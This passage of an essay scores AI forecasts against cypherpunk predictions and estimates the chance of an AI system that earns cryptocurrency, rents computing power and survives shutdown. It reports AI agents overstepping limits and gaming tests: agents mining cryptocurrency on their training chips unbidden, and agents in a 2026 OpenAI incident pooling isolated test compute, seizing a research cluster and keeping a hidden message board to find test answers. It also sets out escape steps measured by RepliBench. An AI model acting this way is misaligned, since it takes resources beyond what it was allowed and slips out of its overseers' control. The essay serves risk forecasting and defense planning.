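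The pace formula lets us compare *AI 2027* with the cypherpunks' forecasts. May's manifesto allowed ten years, and the forecasts that came true took a median of 21.5, so they moved at 10 / 21.5, or 47 percent, of the forecast pace. The spread of encryption reached 87 percent and self-executing contracts only 37 percent. *AI 2027* was at 65 to 90 percent before November, ahead of most of the cypherpunks' forecasts. But that figure covers only a short part of a scenario that is still unfolding. A check of May's forecasts in 1990 would have found faster computers and the first plans for remailers, but no sign that digital cash would be delayed by a decade.

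Scoring the dates is harder when the forecasters keep changing them. At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for AI that can replace a company's programmers was late 2029. By April it had moved to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). By August it was November 2027. Other people's expectations shifted too. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) describes finishing an explanation of why people expected advanced AI later than before, just as everything changed. Revising a forecast is sensible, but a scorer has to choose in advance which version to score.

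Even one version of a scenario can have more than one date to score. The *AI 2027* team has since explained that 2027 was its single most likely year and that its members' median dates were later. These are consistent because the forecast for an event that might come soon or take decades has a long tail of late dates, which makes the median later than the most likely year. Eli Lifland's own median for superhuman coding was 2030. If it arrives in 2028, it will be a year later than in the scenario and two years earlier than his median.

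Some recent forecasts will be no easier to score than May's. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano sees a potential takeover by AI within 6 to 12 months. "Potential" has the same problem as May's "make possible", since a 2027 without a takeover wouldn't refute the forecast. *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, is easier to score because *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) states in advance what evidence would reverse each verdict. So far it rates three of the essay's main predictions as on track, four as undecided, and one, that freely available models would fade, as clearly wrong.

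### Marks for the forecasts that have come due

| | Outcome | Timing | Mechanism | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI breaks into other machines to gain resources (Omohundro) | 2 | No date | 1 | Open |
| AI pursues aims its makers didn't intend (Yudkowsky, Bostrom) | 2 | No date | 1 | Open |
| AI becomes expert at finding security flaws (*AI 2027*) | 2 | About a year early | 2 | Open |
| AI speeds up AI research (*AI 2027*) | 2 | Perhaps 5 months early | Not scored | Open |
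| China merges its AI projects (*AI 2027*) | 0 | Missed (mid-2026) | 0 | 0 |

The forecast about security flaws gets full marks for mechanism because, in the scenario, training a model to write code also makes it a good hacker, and Anthropic explained Mythos Preview's hacking ability the same way. The speed-up has no mechanism score because most of the evidence about its causes is secret.

These five forecasts earn 8 of 10 points for outcome and 4 of 8 for mechanism. The cypherpunks also scored better on outcome than on mechanism, though their mechanisms did worse than these. The clearest failures in *AI 2027* so far resemble the cypherpunks' failures, in that they concern what a government and the public would do. Five forecasts, chosen because their results were clear, are too few and too selective to support broader conclusions.

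### An AI system that pays for its own computing

An open scenario has no outcome to score, so it needs different treatment. In one example, which combines the cypherpunks' forecasts with those about AI, a system earns digital money, uses it to rent computing power, and becomes hard to shut down. The idea dates back to at least 2011, when Gregory Maxwell, a Bitcoin developer, described a program called StorJ that would sell file storage for bitcoin, pay for its own servers and launch copies of itself. *AI 2027* includes a version in which OpenBrain's safety team finds, in January 2027, that its latest model could probably survive and copy itself if it escaped.

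To make the scenario testable, suppose it makes these claims:

- Outcome: an AI system obtains money and computing power without permission, and keeps running for 30 days after its developer or the police try to stop it.
- Timing: this happens by the end of 2028.
- Consequence: the system causes at least $1 billion in damage before anyone stops it.
- Mechanism: it earns the money in cryptocurrency and rents the computing power, instead of stealing either.

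The outcome has three links, which are getting money, getting computing power and surviving a shutdown.

**Money.** This link rests on a cypherpunk forecast that came true. A program can hold the key to a cryptocurrency wallet as easily as a person can, and no bank has to approve the account. The controls on exchanges matter mainly when someone converts cryptocurrency to ordinary money, and a system that paid its suppliers in cryptocurrency might never need to. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen sent $50,000 in bitcoin to a chatbot called Truth Terminal, which later owned joke coins worth more than $1 million on paper, though its creator kept control of the wallet.

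Earning a steady income is harder. In 2025 Anthropic let Claude run a small shop in its office for about a month, and Claude lost money, partly by selling metal cubes for less than they cost. Models have improved a lot since, but Wiblin's review of 2026 still has a chapter on AI struggling to run a business.

AI agents may profit from theft sooner. In December 2025, researchers working with Anthropic had AI agents search simulated copies of 2,849 recent smart contracts with no known flaws. The agents found two new flaws, worth $3,694. The search cost $3,476 for one of the models, which would have left a profit of $218. Better and cheaper models lower the cost of breaking in, which makes it harder for contracts to satisfy Szabo's rule about vending machines. Stolen money would count toward the outcome but not the mechanism.

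**Computing power.** A large model needs specialized chips. Renting eight of them at a typical 2025 price of about $2.50 an hour each costs $14,400 a month, so a profit of $218 would pay for less than half a day. Some hosting companies accept cryptocurrency and ask few questions, but the better ones check identities. In 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute tested this whole chain of steps with a set of tasks called RepliBench. The best models it tested, which are now well over a year old, could already rent servers and copy a model's files from a weakly protected computer. They had trouble with identity checks and with setting up copies that would keep running.

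A system can also take computing power that belongs to someone else. A research team linked to Alibaba reported at the end of 2025 that an agent had started mining cryptocurrency on the chips used to train it, without being told to. OpenAI says that in the 2026 incident, the agents pooled the computing power of tests it had meant to keep apart and gained control of one of its research clusters. The company calls the incident a "warning shot" and expects many other models to reach similar abilities soon. A model that anyone can download wouldn't have to escape, because a person could start it and leave it running unattended.

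**Surviving a shutdown.** The cypherpunks' record is mixed. DigiCash, e-gold and Huione each depended on a company, and all three closed, while Bitcoin is still running. An AI system that rents computers depends on its hosts, any of which can cut it off, but with copies at several hosts it could move, as the drug sellers did when police seized a market. Software doesn't need intelligence to persist. Conficker, a worm released in 2008, was still on hundreds of thousands of computers ten years later. But Conficker was tiny, and a leading AI model is far too big to hide on a laptop.

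The OpenAI incident is weaker evidence for this link than it may look, because it shows that the agents were hard to notice, not that they were hard to shut down. The first note appeared on May 12, and OpenAI traced the activity 68 days later, on July 19. In early July it rebuilt the software store for other reasons, which wiped the message board, but the agents soon had a new one. OpenAI began stopping the tests the same day it understood what was happening, and its account doesn't mention any resistance.

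### Multiplying the links

Suppose there is a 0.7 chance that the outcome ever happens, a 0.3 chance that it happens by the end of 2028 if it happens at all, and a 0.2 chance that the full consequence follows if it does. These values are illustrations, not measurements. The chance of the whole forecast coming true is:

0.7 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.042

That is about 1 in 24. Requiring the forecast mechanism as well, at 0.5, halves it to 0.021, or about 1 in 48.

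Each value draws on both records. For the outcome, the cypherpunks' expected hit rate is 0.55 if only full marks count and 0.82 if near misses also count, and 0.7 is between them. That is still demanding, because three links in a row reach 0.7 only if each has a chance of about 0.89, given the earlier ones. For timing, none of the six cypherpunk forecasts that came true met its deadline, which gives an expected rate of 1 in 8. AI forecasts have come much closer to their dates, so 0.3 seems fair. The 0.2 for consequence matches the cypherpunks' record if their nine forecasts count as three. The 0.5 for mechanism is generous by the same standard, and theft already looks easier than honest work.

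These conditions are easy to get wrong. The 0.3 is the chance of meeting the date *if* the outcome ever happens. Someone who thinks the overall chance of the outcome by 2028 is 0.3 has already included the 0.7 and should multiply only by 0.2, which gives 0.06.

The harm could also come after the forecast date. Without the deadline, the chance of the full consequence is 0.7 × 0.2, or 0.14, assuming that a late system would be as harmful as one that arrived on time. The 0.042 is therefore the right number for judging the forecaster, while 0.14 is closer to what someone planning a defense needs. The mechanism should count only when judging the forecaster, since the damage could come by a route that nobody forecast.

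In a product, doubling any value doubles the result, so the one that matters most is the one that could most easily be several times too high or too low. The table changes one value at a time, over a range that a reasonable person might defend:

| | Value used | Range | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome ever | 0.7 | 0.5 to 0.95 | 0.030 to 0.057 |
| By the end of 2028, if ever | 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.6 | 0.014 to 0.084 |
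| Full consequence, if on time | 0.2 | 0.05 to 0.6 | 0.011 to 0.126 |

The result depends most on the consequence, whose range changes it by a factor of 12, compared with 6 for the date and about 2 for the outcome. Most public argument is about the outcome (whether AI systems will be able to do such things) and the date (how soon). Being certain that the outcome will happen one day would raise the result only from 0.042 to 0.06.

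The value for the consequence also has the least evidence behind it. The 2026 agents took a limited amount of private data and, according to OpenAI, didn't affect its customers' data or its products. That is only one case, in which the agents were looking for test answers and the company could switch them off.

The most informative observation would be a system that passed the outcome test before the deadline. The first two values would then become 1, and the chance of the full consequence would rise from 0.042 to 0.2, even if nobody had learned anything about how harmful such systems are. The following weeks would provide evidence about that harm. Suppose the system's income and number of copies kept growing, and such growth is four times as likely for a system that will go on to do $1 billion in damage as for one that won't. The odds would rise from 1:4 to 1:1, and the chance from 0.2 to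 0.5. If hosts cut off its copies and their number fell instead, and that was four times as likely for a system that won't do that much damage, the odds would fall from 1:4 to 1:16, a chance of about 0.06.

Smaller signs would come first. An agent paying its own hosting bill for a month, with no person topping up its wallet, would be a reason to raise the 0.3. So would models getting past identity checks and keeping their copies running in a test like RepliBench. If neither happened by the end of 2027, the 0.3 should come down, because half the time allowed would be gone.
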